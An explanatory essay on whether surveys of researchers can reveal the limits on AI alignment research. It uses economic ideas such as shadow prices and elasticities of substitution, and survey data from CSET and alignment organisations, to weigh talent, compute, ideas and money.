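# Can surveys of researchers tell funders what limits alignment research?

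## What it means for a resource to limit research

AI alignment research, part of the wider field of AI safety, studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, and how to find out when they don't. Charitable foundations, governments and AI companies fund this work, and before choosing projects they often ask researchers what is holding them back: compute, talent, ideas or money. How far a funder should act on the answers depends partly on how candid and well informed the researchers are, and partly on what it means for a resource to limit research.

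Suppose a foundation has one budget and four things it could buy. It could pay for compute, meaning processing time on AI chips (usually counted in GPU-hours, one chip running for one hour) or paid access to models that companies host. It could pay for new hires. It could pay for researchers' time to develop ideas, or it could make an unrestricted grant and let the lab choose. Real menus look much like this. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research with roughly $40 million behind it, offered money for cloud compute and model access, for salaries on single projects, for new academic labs, and for the general support of research organisations. (Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.)

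The foundation wants to know where its next dollar would do the most, and economists have fairly exact terms for this. The *marginal product* of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with everything else fixed. If an input is a *bottleneck*, or binding constraint, a little more of it would raise output, while adding only other inputs would do little or nothing. The *shadow price* of a constraint is the value of relaxing it by one unit, whether or not anyone sells that unit. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, use shadow prices to ask whether a country is short of skills, because rationing and subsidies can make the market price meaningless. Similarly, free GPU-hours on a university cluster with a two-week queue may have a high shadow price.

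### When every experiment follows the same recipe

Take a lab whose experiments all need the same things in the same amounts. A researcher-week is one person working for one week.

| Input | Needed per experiment | In stock | Enough for | Left after 12 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 experiments | 8,000 |
| Researcher-weeks | 2 | 24 | 12 experiments | 0 |
| Ideas | 1 | 30 | 30 experiments | 18 |

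The lab stops after 12 experiments because its researchers have no time left. It already has 8,000 idle GPU-hours, so another 10,000 would not let it run more experiments. Two more researcher-weeks would allow one more experiment, so the shadow price of a researcher-week is half an experiment. The shadow price of a GPU-hour is zero, regardless of what the cloud provider charges.

Suppose the lab then hires until it has 40 researcher-weeks. It can now run 20 experiments, which is the most its compute allows, so more researcher time would add nothing. The lab was right to say "We are short of people" when it had 24 researcher-weeks, but hiring in response made that answer false.

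Suppose a researcher-week costs $4,000 and 1,000 GPU-hours cost $2,000. If a lab has just enough researcher time and compute for 20 experiments, a $10,000 grant restricted to either salaries or compute buys no extra experiments. An unrestricted $10,000 grant buys two researcher-weeks and 1,000 GPU-hours, enough for one more. This is about the strongest case for unrestricted money, and it assumes that the lab knows how much of each resource an experiment needs and can find somebody to hire. *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, a 2018 post from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns for a similar reason against treating a shortage of money and a shortage of skills as opposites. An organisation can have both shortages, or have neither and still be unable to grow because its managers can't take on anyone else.

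The recipe also leaves out differences between researchers. Suppose each experiment also needs a quarter-week of supervision from a senior researcher, and the lab's only supervisor has three and a half weeks available, enough for 14 experiments. Hiring junior researchers would let the lab run two more experiments, after which further junior hires would add none, although the lab would still accurately describe itself as short of talent. Alignment research seems to be in roughly this position. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published material on hiring, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026 alone, and finds that senior researchers who could mentor them are scarce. 80,000 Hours prefers to name the specific skill needed instead of using the word "talent". The distinction matters to funders because a grant for the wrong kind of hire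 can add nothing to a lab's output.

Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) make a similar argument about national economies in *Growth Diagnostics*. They propose that a government with limited capacity for reform should look for the constraint that would raise welfare most if relaxed slightly, instead of working down a long list of everything wrong with its economy. That welfare gain is the constraint's multiplier, or shadow price, and it is zero when the constraint doesn't bind. The worst-looking problem may have a tiny multiplier. For example, scrapping a very heavy tax on foreign borrowing might do almost nothing for growth if the country lacks investment demand rather than savings. Similarly, the lab might have a cloud contract at three times the going rate, but with 8,000 hours idle, a better contract would help only through the money it saved.

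The lab's director gives the foundation a *stated preference*, which is what someone says they want or would choose. How the director spends the lab's own money is evidence of a *revealed preference*, which is what people's actual choices imply they want when choosing one thing means giving up another. A director who asks for GPUs while 8,000 GPU-hours go unused and three job adverts stay open has stated one preference and revealed a different one. Neither preference is the same as the marginal product, because people can spend even their own money on the wrong thing.

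Santos and Hani, building on the growth work, list four signs that an input binds, most of which have to be observed rather than asked about. Its price, or shadow price, is high. Output rises when more of it arrives. People try to work around the shortage, and those who need little of the input do better than those who need a lot. For compute, the last two signs might be researchers rewriting their code to run on smaller models, and theorists flourishing while groups that train large models shrink. Each sign can have other explanations, so it helps to see several together. Theorists could be flourishing, for example, because theory is more interesting that year. Santos and Hani also insist that the diagnosis is relative. Skills bind only when they are scarcer than the inputs they must be combined with, and nobody can establish that by studying skills alone.

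### When inputs can stand in for one another

Fixed recipes exaggerate. A researcher with little compute can design a more careful experiment, or try the idea on a small model first; a researcher with plenty can run everything and skip some of the thinking. A common way to write this down is the Cobb-Douglas production function, which *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) applies to AI research, with computing resources as the capital and people as the labour. For one lab facing fixed prices, let L be yearly spending on staff and C yearly spending on compute, and let

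output = L^0.7 × C^0.3.

The exponents are *output elasticities*. One per cent more staff raises output by about 0.7%, and one per cent more compute raises it by about 0.3%. In that sense talent is the more important input. Halving the staff would cut output by 38%, and halving the compute by 19%.

Suppose the lab spends $900,000 on staff and $100,000 on compute. The marginal product of a dollar of staff is 0.7 × output ÷ 900,000. For a dollar of compute it is 0.3 × output ÷ 100,000. Divide the second by the first:

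(0.3 ÷ 100,000) ÷ (0.7 ÷ 900,000) ≈ 3.9.

The next dollar would add about 3.9 times as much output if the lab spent it on compute rather than salaries. An extra $10,000 would raise output by about 2.9% if spent on compute and by about 0.8% if spent on salaries. Talent is as important as before, but the lab already has a lot of it, and additional staff would have little compute to work with. If the lab could reallocate its million dollars, it would spend $700,000 on salaries and $300,000 on compute. An extra dollar would then raise output equally in either use, and total output would be about 17% higher than it is now.

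A researcher can truthfully answer "talent" when asked what matters most to their research and "compute" when asked what limits it. Surveys often include only the first kind of question. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) were more careful in *Resource Democratization*. They asked American AI researchers to rate the importance of each input, and asked them separately what they would buy first if a project's budget doubled.

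Even the budget question can have different answers for a small increase and a doubling. If the lab receives a second million dollars, the best plan is to spend roughly the first $286,000 entirely on compute, which brings compute and staff into the right balance, and then split the rest 70 to 30 in favour of staff. Over the whole million, the lab spends $500,000 on each. "Compute first" and "half on people" both describe this plan correctly, but a foundation with $50,000 to give should care only about the first.

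The exponents here are invented, and so is the assumption that staff and compute trade off this smoothly. Economists measure the trade-off with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is zero for the fixed recipe, one for Cobb-Douglas, and higher where one input can easily replace the other. Nobody knows the elasticity for alignment research. For AI companies, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it at between about zero and 2.58, depending on how they modelled the role of compute. The elasticity may also depend on what the compute is used for. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates compute that runs AI systems doing research work, which can replace human labour, from compute for experiments, which may strongly complement it. A lab's accounts record both AI coding agents and experiments as compute,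 but paying for agents is more like hiring someone than running a bigger experiment.

### One researcher, one organisation, the whole field

A doctoral student, a lab and a field can have different bottlenecks at the same time, even if everyone reports theirs correctly. For example, a student might be waiting for time on the cluster while their lab has spare chips, assigned to another team, and can't find a second supervisor. A funder who wants to help the whole field may therefore miss its bottleneck by counting survey answers and funding the most common one.

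Suppose two labs both use the recipe from the table. Lab A is the one already described, with 20,000 GPU-hours, 24 researcher-weeks and 12 experiments. Lab B has plenty of ideas and 28 researcher-weeks but only 6,000 GPU-hours, so it runs six experiments and leaves 16 researcher-weeks unused. Asked what limits their research, A's director says "people" and B's says "compute". Both are right, and a survey would show an even split. Yet together the labs have enough compute and researcher time for 26 experiments. If A lent B its 8,000 idle GPU-hours, the total would rise from 18 experiments to 26 without either lab buying anything. Santos and Hani distinguish a country that has too few skills from one whose firms can't get access to the skills that exist, and the two labs have the second kind of problem. A tally of individual answers would not reveal it, because neither director can see it from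 inside their own lab.

Survey answers about hiring can mislead funders in a different way, because a lab has no reason to subtract the loss to the organisation its new researcher leaves. Suppose a safety researcher adds five experiments a year at one organisation and would add six at another. If she moves, the second organisation gains six, as it told the foundation it would, but the first loses five, so the field gains only one. If she had come from a bank, the field would have gained all six. Where most hires come from other safety teams, adding up what each lab would gain from "one more researcher" therefore overstates what the field would gain, possibly by a great deal.

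The large AI companies hire safety staff from one another. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reported in January 2026 that Andrea Vallone, who had founded a safety research team at OpenAI, had moved to Anthropic. Within three weeks, The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported that Scandinaro had left Anthropic to become OpenAI's Head of Preparedness. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading companies as a single, tightly connected ecosystem. Such moves can do some good if the person fits the new job better, but filling these two posts did not increase the total number of senior safety people by two.

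How much a hire helps the field depends on where the person would otherwise have worked, which differs by role. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds that organisations can usually recruit finance and legal staff from outside the field, but often have to recruit programme managers from within it because the job requires knowing the field. Funding for finance and legal posts therefore brings people in, while funding for programme managers may mostly move them between organisations and can raise everyone's costs. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an employer with ten equally paid staff that has to raise all salaries by 10% to attract an eleventh. The new recruit then costs about twice the old salary, because the other ten get the rise too. An organisation that says it would hire at today's salaries may be right if it alone gets a grant, but wrong if every organisation gets the same one.

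Funders have bottlenecks too, and a dispute from May 2026 shows how hard it is to infer the field's shortage from one organisation's. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026), who worked at Coefficient Giving, wrote that the organisation was short of people to find and vet grants. It expected to direct around $1 billion in AI grants that year from its main funding partner, and with one grantmaker fewer, millions of dollars would usually "just sit in an account for another year". The blogger Scott Alexander replied that he could immediately think of five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million. lukeprog answered, in part, that a group can have good uses for more money that still fall below the funder's bar "on the current margin", which is again the distinction between total and marginal value.

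Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, questioned whether the field as a whole needs more grantmakers. By a rough count of 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 full-time grantmakers, there were already only 28 people for each grantmaker, and he suggested that plentiful money might equally mean grantmakers should do the research themselves. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the ratio misses the point because much of the job is drawing new people into the field. If a new grantmaker mostly brings in founders and researchers from elsewhere, Coefficient Giving's bottleneck is also the field's. But if the new grantmaker mostly approves renewals and would otherwise have been a good alignment researcher, lukeprog has correctly described a shortage at one organisation, and filling it would take a researcher the field also needs.

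### Why ideas are the hardest input to price

A funder can pay for compute and salaries, but it can't buy ideas directly. An idea here is a research direction that someone judges worth pursuing and could test given the people and the compute. A funder can pay for time in which researchers might come up with ideas, but the same researchers run the experiments. In the first lab, where researcher-weeks are the limit, two weeks of one person's thinking means one fewer experiment. With 18 ideas already waiting, that looks like a poor use of the time.

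The answer "ideas" looks poor only because the table counts ideas as if they were interchangeable. The figure of 30 depends on who drew up the list. A stricter judge might keep only eight, leaving the lab with eight experiments worth running and eight researcher-weeks to spare, so that the bottleneck is ideas rather than talent. The two judges would still agree about every fact in the lab's accounts. The number of GPU-hours doesn't depend on anyone's standards in this way. So a researcher who answers "ideas" may be reporting high standards as much as a shortage, and one who answers "talent" may mean people with better ideas. 80,000 Hours lists "insights" separately from funding among possible bottlenecks, which seems right, but a funder who wanted to buy insights would probably end up paying somebody's salary.

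No one knows what an idea is worth until someone has tried it, and trying it uses up other inputs, such as compute. Whitfill and Wu say this is why sceptics doubt that cleverness can replace compute indefinitely, since researchers eventually have to test their ideas in experiments that need a lot of compute. A lab with no compute may therefore have a long list of promising ideas because it hasn't been able to rule any out.

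Ideas are also what economists call *non-rival*, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much for everybody else. Santos and Hani trace modern growth theory's interest in knowledge to this property. Hiring a researcher takes them away from another team, but a published method is available to every team, so its value to the field can be many times its value to the team that thought of it. A lab asked what it would give for six months of thinking time will reasonably count only the value to itself.

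The funder must then rely on its own judgement of ideas it may not be well placed to judge. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas in its call and said that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew. Applicants could propose new agendas for aligning superintelligent systems, or conceptual work on the risks, but Open Philanthropy told them to expect a high bar for both.

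## What researchers say limits their work

In June and July 2022, Gelles and colleagues surveyed American AI researchers for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asking what their projects depended on and what had got in their way. Proposals to spend $2.25 billion on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give researchers shared access to computing power and data, were based on the belief that researchers needed compute most. Gelles and colleagues wanted to know whether the researchers agreed.

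This survey closed four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its percentages are too old to base a budget on today. But the same respondents answered several differently worded questions about compute, data and people, so we can see how much the ranking depends on the question.

### American AI researchers in 2022

Gelles and colleagues compiled email addresses for 27,172 authors at American institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences. They added 3,894 people with technical AI jobs in industry, found through LinkedIn data. Of these 31,066 people, 410 finished the questionnaire and 123 answered part of it, a response rate of about 1.7%, or 1.3% counting only finished questionnaires. The rate among people who could have answered is somewhat higher, since some addresses no longer worked and some people on the list didn't work on AI systems. Two-thirds of those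 who finished were academics. The median response took eight minutes for 30 to 35 questions, or about 15 seconds a question.

Respondents first had to think of the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field. For that project, 90% rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" very or extremely important, against 52% for "large amounts of compute" and 51% for "unique data". Two-thirds said this was also their most compute-intensive project, so most of them can't have been thinking of pencil-and-paper work. The wording favors talent, though, because it is hard to think of any research for which skill is unimportant, while many projects need some compute but not a large amount.

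CSET then asked what respondents would spend money on first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled. Hiring was the choice of 52%, while about a fifth chose compute and a similar share chose collecting or cleaning data. The 52% combines two options, "hiring researchers" and "hiring more programmers or engineers". If respondents had split evenly between these, each would have had 26%, not far ahead of compute. The combined figure is useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for salaries at all, but it doesn't show whether respondents would hire researchers or engineers first.

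A third group of questions covered how often in the past two years a shortage of compute, data or available researchers had led respondents to reject, revise or abandon a project. Respondents had rejected and abandoned projects less often for lack of compute than for lack of data or researchers, and 43% had never rejected one for lack of compute. However, 76% had revised a project at least "sometimes" because they had too little compute, and on average respondents had revised projects about as often for lack of compute as for lack of researchers.

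This is roughly what one would expect if other things can partly substitute for compute. A project short of GPUs can often go ahead in a reduced form, but a project that nobody has time to work on is harder to shrink. Counting only abandoned projects would therefore understate how much a compute shortage changes research, because much of the effect is on projects that went ahead.

It would also miss the projects that researchers never considered. In a free-text answer, one respondent described deliberately choosing work that a lack of compute didn't block, and added that "there are several lifetimes worth of projects in these areas". Another respondent, who might have had the same hardware, complained that reviewers often reject papers for having too few experiments when the researchers lacked the compute to run more.

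Academic and industry researchers reported similar numbers of GPU-hours for their most compute-intensive projects, although a common view at the time was that industry was rapidly pulling ahead in computing power. The academics may still have had less computing power, because these figures count an hour on an old chip the same as an hour on a new one. Academics also reported paying less for compute and were more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access, but they were not significantly more worried about compute over the next decade. In both groups, the people most worried about compute were those who already used a lot of it.

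The low response rate matters mainly because people who answered may have differed from people who didn't. Sampling error is only about five percentage points either way on a figure like 52%. If those who would hire first were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share who would hire first was about 35%, still ahead of the 27% or so who would buy compute first. Compute would lead only if people who would hire first had been more than 2.6 times as likely to respond as people who would buy compute first. That seems unlikely, though possible, for a questionnaire largely about compute. CSET also collected 47 responses by passing the survey around professional networks. It left them out of the main analysis and found that including them changed none of its core results.

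### Compute since 2022

The largest models have moved much further out of academic reach since then. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, a November 2026 paper on access and funding, the compute used to train notable AI models doubles roughly every five months. At that pace, it would have grown more than a thousandfold since CSET's survey. The paper also reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and that the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia. In a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

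Four GPUs is also about what researchers use. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gathered hardware details from papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as chatbots. The median paper accepted at one of eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 used four GPUs. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. Most of those projects had used between one and eight GPUs, with no clear rise over the years.

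Hao and colleagues asked authors what compute they had used, but the answers don't show whether academics have about as much as they need. Researchers with four GPUs will plan projects for four GPUs, so a funder can't learn from their answers what they would have done with 40. Projects that nobody started for lack of hardware never become papers, so the answers don't cover them either.

Published papers are unreliable even as a record of how many GPUs researchers used. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the number of GPUs stated in the text with the number the first author gave them. The author reported using more GPUs than the paper stated in 46% of cases and fewer in 15%. Respondents explained that some experiments were left out of the final paper, and that they had often run experiments on several set-ups and reported only the main one. A foundation that estimated a lab's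 needs from its publications would therefore tend to guess too low.

CSET surveyed only people at American institutions and companies, and access to compute is a different problem in poorer places. *Bangladesh AI Readiness* (2026), a study of academics, industry and government in Bangladesh, describes the lack of GPUs as the most vivid form of scarcity there. Some students learn machine learning only as mathematics because they have nothing to run it on. One junior developer, who had never used GPUs in a real setting, missed a deadline at work. In that case, a shortage of compute had become a shortage of talent a few years later. A survey that made the developer's employer choose between the two would have recorded only the shortage of talent.

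### What people in alignment say

No survey on CSET's scale seems to have asked alignment researchers the same questions. A smaller one from February 2026 covered attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the effort to prevent human extinction and similar catastrophes. The organisers surveyed them before the meeting, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Along with the results, the organisers reported broad agreement among attendees that talent, rather than funding, was the binding constraint on AI safety.

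The organisers took that finding from memos that attendees had written for the meeting, not from the questionnaire, and they did not say how many memos made the point or how many disputed it. The questionnaire asked about the probability of catastrophe, when AI that could do most jobs would arrive, and which risks and sub-fields should get more resources. It did not ask respondents to choose between talent and funding.

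The survey question closest to a funder's problem asked whether the community should direct more or less resources, "on the current margin", to each of several risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78. Takeover by misaligned AI, the risk that alignment research most directly addresses, scored −0.14, and almost all of the lean against it came from people who expected highly capable AI later. In a separate question, respondents could pick up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Technical AI safety research was picked by 15%, which put it tenth of 14, well behind advocacy and policy.

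One critic argued that the −0.14 was unsurprising because respondents could have understood the question in two ways. Some probably wanted everything to grow and answered "more" for most of the list. Others may have assumed a fixed total, so that more for one risk meant less for another. The difference matters a lot for a number this close to zero. If 20 of the 59 wanted growth everywhere and gave misaligned AI a +1, the other 39 must have averaged about −0.7, which is a fairly strong wish to move resources elsewhere. If all 59 assumed a fixed total, −0.14 means that on average they would barely change the amount.

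The same critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, and had then recommended memos arguing for more attention to human takeover before polling them about it. The critic guessed that the invited group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. An organiser accepted that a meeting about existential risk selects for certain views, but thought the memos had less influence than the critic suggested, because attendees' votes decided which memos got prominence after the start and many respondents had probably filled in the survey before reading them. Another commenter listed five groups that also claim to care about existential risk but don't fit the views the critic had described, including academic machine learning and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee replied that about two and a half of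 the five were "decently" represented.

The guest list may have skewed the claim about talent. Leaders of organisations that already have money are likely to notice that they can't find people. Someone whose project never got a grant is less likely to run an organisation, and so less likely to be invited. Scott Alexander, in the dispute about grantmakers, named five groups that could each absorb another $10 million, a shortage of funding that established leaders might not have raised at a meeting.

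In August 2026, Beth Barnes, who heads METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, took the same view as the memos. Barnes told Business Insider, in an interview that 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) relayed in Chinese, that METR could raise the money it needed but was held back by the supply of talent. METR then had 35 staff and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes would ideally have made the team many times larger. This statement is clearer than the summit's because Barnes knows METR's accounts, but it describes one well-known organisation with unusually good access to donors.

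"Talent" here doesn't specify what sort of person is missing. To find out, MATS Research, which trains people entering AI safety and places them with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Interviewees described the familiar mix of many capable juniors and too few senior people to supervise them, even where there was money for more staff. Organisations respond by hiring only people who need little supervision, and they rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, because a bad hire would use up supervision they can't spare.

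A few large organisations, by contrast, had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal limits on headcount. A funder can't do much about that with a grant.

Interviewees expected AI to make the shortage worse. Senior engineers were better at using AI coding tools because they could recognise badly designed code and send it back, while juniors often accepted it and left others to rewrite it. At the time of the interviews, organisations mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing research agenda, but most of the technical organisations expected people who could create new research paradigms to become more valuable within two years.

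MATS Research chose the organisations based on its own view of the field, one person did all the interviews, and the result is a synthesis of impressions rather than a count. The interviews were also designed to be about talent. An hour of questions about hiring will produce a good account of hiring problems, but a lab whose researchers are idle for lack of GPUs has little reason to mention that shortage. When a reader asked how well the predictions in MATS Research's 2024 report had held up, the reply was that nobody had formally checked, although they seemed right in direction.

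### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Alignment surveys provide less information about ideas, but a recent survey of scientists in general covered a closely related topic. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain about how AI had changed their work. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

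A backlog of hypotheses grows at the same rate whether they are good or bad, so this finding alone doesn't show that many scientists are limited by testing rather than ideas. When Gamble asked about the quality of the hypotheses in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Mihai Codreanu said that the study had not looked at it, though he suspected that many were worth considering. About half the respondents also said that AI had pushed them towards safer projects. Scientists could easily have many safe hypotheses to test and still lack good ideas, and testing one better idea could be worth more than testing all the rest.

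Researchers from Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and several universities ran the study and recruited respondents through online panels. Hall pointed out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that this may have brought in too many frequent users of AI, whose backlogs are presumably growing fastest. The respondents also came from many sciences. Nearly a quarter said that physical experiments or data collection held them back, a limit more familiar to a laboratory biologist than to an alignment researcher who works entirely on a computer. Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields can go from hypothesis to test without leaving the computer, but still face limits on compute, good data and benchmarks.

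Checking AI output takes time in every field. Among scientists who saved time by using AI, nearly half spent more than a quarter of the saved time verifying its output. In an alignment lab, this would take up the attention of senior researchers, which MATS Research's interviewees said was scarce. If so, a lab that got many more ideas and much more code from AI could end up with a worse shortage of supervisors.

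### How the ranking changes with the question

So far CSET's respondents look fairly consistent in putting people ahead of compute, and they mostly wanted to hire first. But when CSET asked which of five things they would find useful for the government to provide, they chose compute far more often than technical staff. Grants came first with 325 selections, followed by compute (268), data (238), technical staff (148), and guidelines and standards (124).

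Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers want flexibility when someone else supplies the resource. A grant can pay for almost anything, and compute can run any computation, but government technical staff might be outsiders whom the researchers had no chance to vet. One respondent preferred money because "government is generally bad at predicting what resources will be needed". This seems a good explanation, but the list also didn't include researchers, so someone who wanted to hire a postdoc could do so only by choosing the grant. The popularity of grants may therefore partly reflect the same wish to hire seen in answers to the budget question.

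Respondents could also choose several items, and they made 1,103 selections in total, or between two and three each. Choosing compute therefore showed that a respondent thought it would be useful, but not that they preferred it to the other items. About a fifth would have bought compute first, so at least about 150 respondents would have welcomed it from the government but spent their own extra budget on something else. Because of the ethics rules covering the survey, CSET has not released individual answers, so outsiders can't check who these people were or what they wanted more.

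CSET also asked respondents what had driven progress in the field as a whole over the past decade. Compute came first, and the number of researchers came near the bottom. The table shows these answers alongside the others.

| Type of question | What respondents considered | Came first | Came lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | What mattered to their most significant project | Talent (90%) | Compute (52%), data (51%) |
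| First spending priority | Their project's budget doubling | People (52%) | Compute and data (about a fifth each) |
| Abandoned or rejected projects | Shortages over two years | Data and researchers, about level | Compute |
| Preferred gift | Useful things for government to provide | Grants (325) | Compute (268), data (238), technical staff (148), guidelines (124) |
| Cause of progress | AI as a whole over the past decade | Compute (59% strongly agreed) | Data (47%), support for AI projects (33%), more researchers (32%), better algorithms (31%) |

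Compute ranks last or nearly last in some rows and first in another, but one respondent could give all of these answers truthfully. For example, a researcher's best paper might have depended on a modest cluster and, most of all, a clever colleague. If the budget doubled, the researcher would hire another. None of the researcher's projects would have failed for lack of GPUs, because none was planned to need many. The researcher would still welcome free government compute, and could see that the decade's famous results had come from people with far more compute.

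The researcher might also expect the next decade to be different. Only 40% of respondents strongly agreed that compute would drive progress over the following ten years, while the figure for better algorithms rose from 31% for the past to 53% for the future. So even with nearly identical wording, the leading answer changed when the question moved from the past to the future, which is the period funders pay for.

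*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI venues. For each input, it asked how much less AI would have advanced in the previous ten years if the world had had half the amount. Respondents estimated the largest loss from halving the fall in the price of compute, and one of the smallest from halving researcher effort. That fits the last row of the table better than the first, as one might expect, since both that row and this survey's question are about the field as a whole. But an unexpectedly large number of people answered that there would have been no difference, or that all progress would have disappeared, and the survey team suspected that some had misunderstood the question. Asking about a specific change in an input is closer to what economists mean by its value, but people seem to find it harder to answer than a question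 about importance.

For a foundation choosing between salaries and cloud credits, the importance ratings are probably the least useful of CSET's answers, because they describe inputs the project already had. The answers about rejected and abandoned projects at least describe real events, but only for people who had planned something they couldn't do. The budget question is closest to an unrestricted grant, and the government question is closest to an offer of credits. Both would be more informative if they specified amounts. A researcher who ticked "compute" in the government question gave up nothing, and might have answered differently if asked to choose between $20,000 of GPU time and $20,000 towards a salary.

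## Why sincere answers can be wrong

Researchers who don't shade their answers to win grants can still be wrong about what limits their work, and better survey wording wouldn't fix every error. To answer accurately, they have to imagine what they would do with more of some resource and compare that with what they do now. They can get this wrong in several ways, some of which inflate the reported need for compute or talent while others hide it.

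### Shortages that people have learned to work around

The CSET respondent who avoided projects that needed more compute than they had also wrote, "I'd love to have compute resources". Someone who works this way could truthfully report never having rejected a project for lack of compute. Gelles and colleagues interpreted the 43% who reported this as a sign that some researchers can pursue the research they want with the compute they have. Some surely can, but others may have chosen projects to fit their compute, as this respondent did.

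Rebecca Gelles and Ronnie Kinoshita, two of the CSET researchers, thought this kind of adaptation mainly explained their results. In an AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), they said that academics with little compute had settled into subfields that need little, and so worried less about it than policymakers expected. They added that more compute might still help the next set of researchers, or let researchers solve problems that nobody can solve now.

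Suppose a researcher has 2,000 GPU-hours and two possible projects. The small one needs all 2,000 and would be worth six points on some scale of research value. The large one needs 50,000 and would be worth ten. She does the small one. Another 5,000 GPU-hours would add nothing, so compute isn't her bottleneck by the strict definition. Another 48,000 would let her do the large project instead, a gain of four points. If she says compute doesn't limit her, she is therefore right about a modest grant of cloud credits but wrong about a national computing cluster.

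If she spends five more years on small projects, her answer will become more accurate, but for a bad reason. She will have become good at careful work on small models without learning to run a large training job, so the 48,000 GPU-hours will be worth less to her. They may still be worth as much to a student who hasn't chosen a speciality, but CSET mostly surveyed people who had.

Academics who used the most compute were more worried about future access than any other group. Gelles and colleagues suggest that some researchers choose topics or methods that require a lot of compute, and then need more to continue. They also warn that heavy users would probably be the keenest to take up any new supply, so a programme meant for everyone could widen the gap between them and the rest. A funder who allocated GPUs according to how worried researchers were would send them to people who already have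 many. That might be the best use of the GPUs, but the worry is poor evidence for it, because a researcher committed to a compute-intensive method needs more compute whether or not the method is any good.

People adapt to a lack of staff too. A lab that has never managed to hire an engineer will plan projects that don't need one, and may eventually stop mentioning engineers. Adapting to a shortage can also lead researchers to overreport a lack of ideas. A researcher who considers only projects that need little compute will run out of good ones sooner, and may then report a lack of ideas that more compute would fix.

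### Why busy organisations report more obstacles

Economists who study innovation have found a similar pattern in much larger samples. *What Hampers Innovation?* (D'Este, Iammarino and colleagues, 2012) describes studies of Canadian and Italian firms in which the firms that innovated most also reported the most obstacles. The usual explanation is that a firm discovers many problems only by trying something new, not that obstacles are good for innovation. D'Este and colleagues call these problems *revealed barriers*, and they call a barrier *deterring* if it looks so hard to overcome that the firm never tries.

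To look for both kinds, D'Este and colleagues used a 2005 government survey of British firms with at least ten employees. Firms rated 11 possible obstacles and said which of seven innovation activities they had done over three years, such as in-house research, buying new machinery or training staff. The researchers set aside 3,126 firms that had neither innovated nor met any obstacle, because these probably did not want to innovate. For each kind of obstacle, the table gives the share of the other 12,024 firms that rated at least one as highly important.

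| Kind of obstacle | No innovation activities | 1–2 activities | 3–4 activities | 5–7 activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 30.7% | 29.0% | 36.6% | 42.8% |
| Knowledge, including lack of qualified staff | 12.1% | 10.8% | 13.1% | 15.2% |
| Market | 19.0% | 15.3% | 17.4% | 19.7% |
| Regulation | 16.8% | 14.5% | 15.4% | 18.5% |

Firms that did not innovate complained more about obstacles to innovation than firms that innovated a little, and the most innovative firms complained more than either. Some of the inactive firms had presumably wanted to innovate and given up, while the most active kept meeting new difficulties. After D'Este and colleagues allowed for size, industry and region, this pattern remained clear for cost obstacles and for market obstacles, such as competition from established firms. They lacked suitable data, so they did not try to correct for the possibility that obstacles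 also affect how much a firm innovates.

The first column of figures depends heavily on which firms are counted. It covers about 2,770 inactive firms. Adding back the 3,126 that were left out would cut the share of inactive firms troubled by cost from 31% to about 14%, and the dip would become an upward slope, much as in the earlier studies. D'Este and colleagues seem right to exclude those firms, since about 60% of them said that market conditions gave them no need to innovate. Deciding whom to count is harder in a survey of alignment researchers. Most people outside the field never wanted to join it, but some wanted to and gave up, and there is no list of them.

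Active labs tend to report the barriers their work reveals, so those that run many experiments will name compute more often, and those that are expanding will name talent more often. A lab that tests many ideas will also find that more of them are bad, so it might be more willing to say it lacks good ones.

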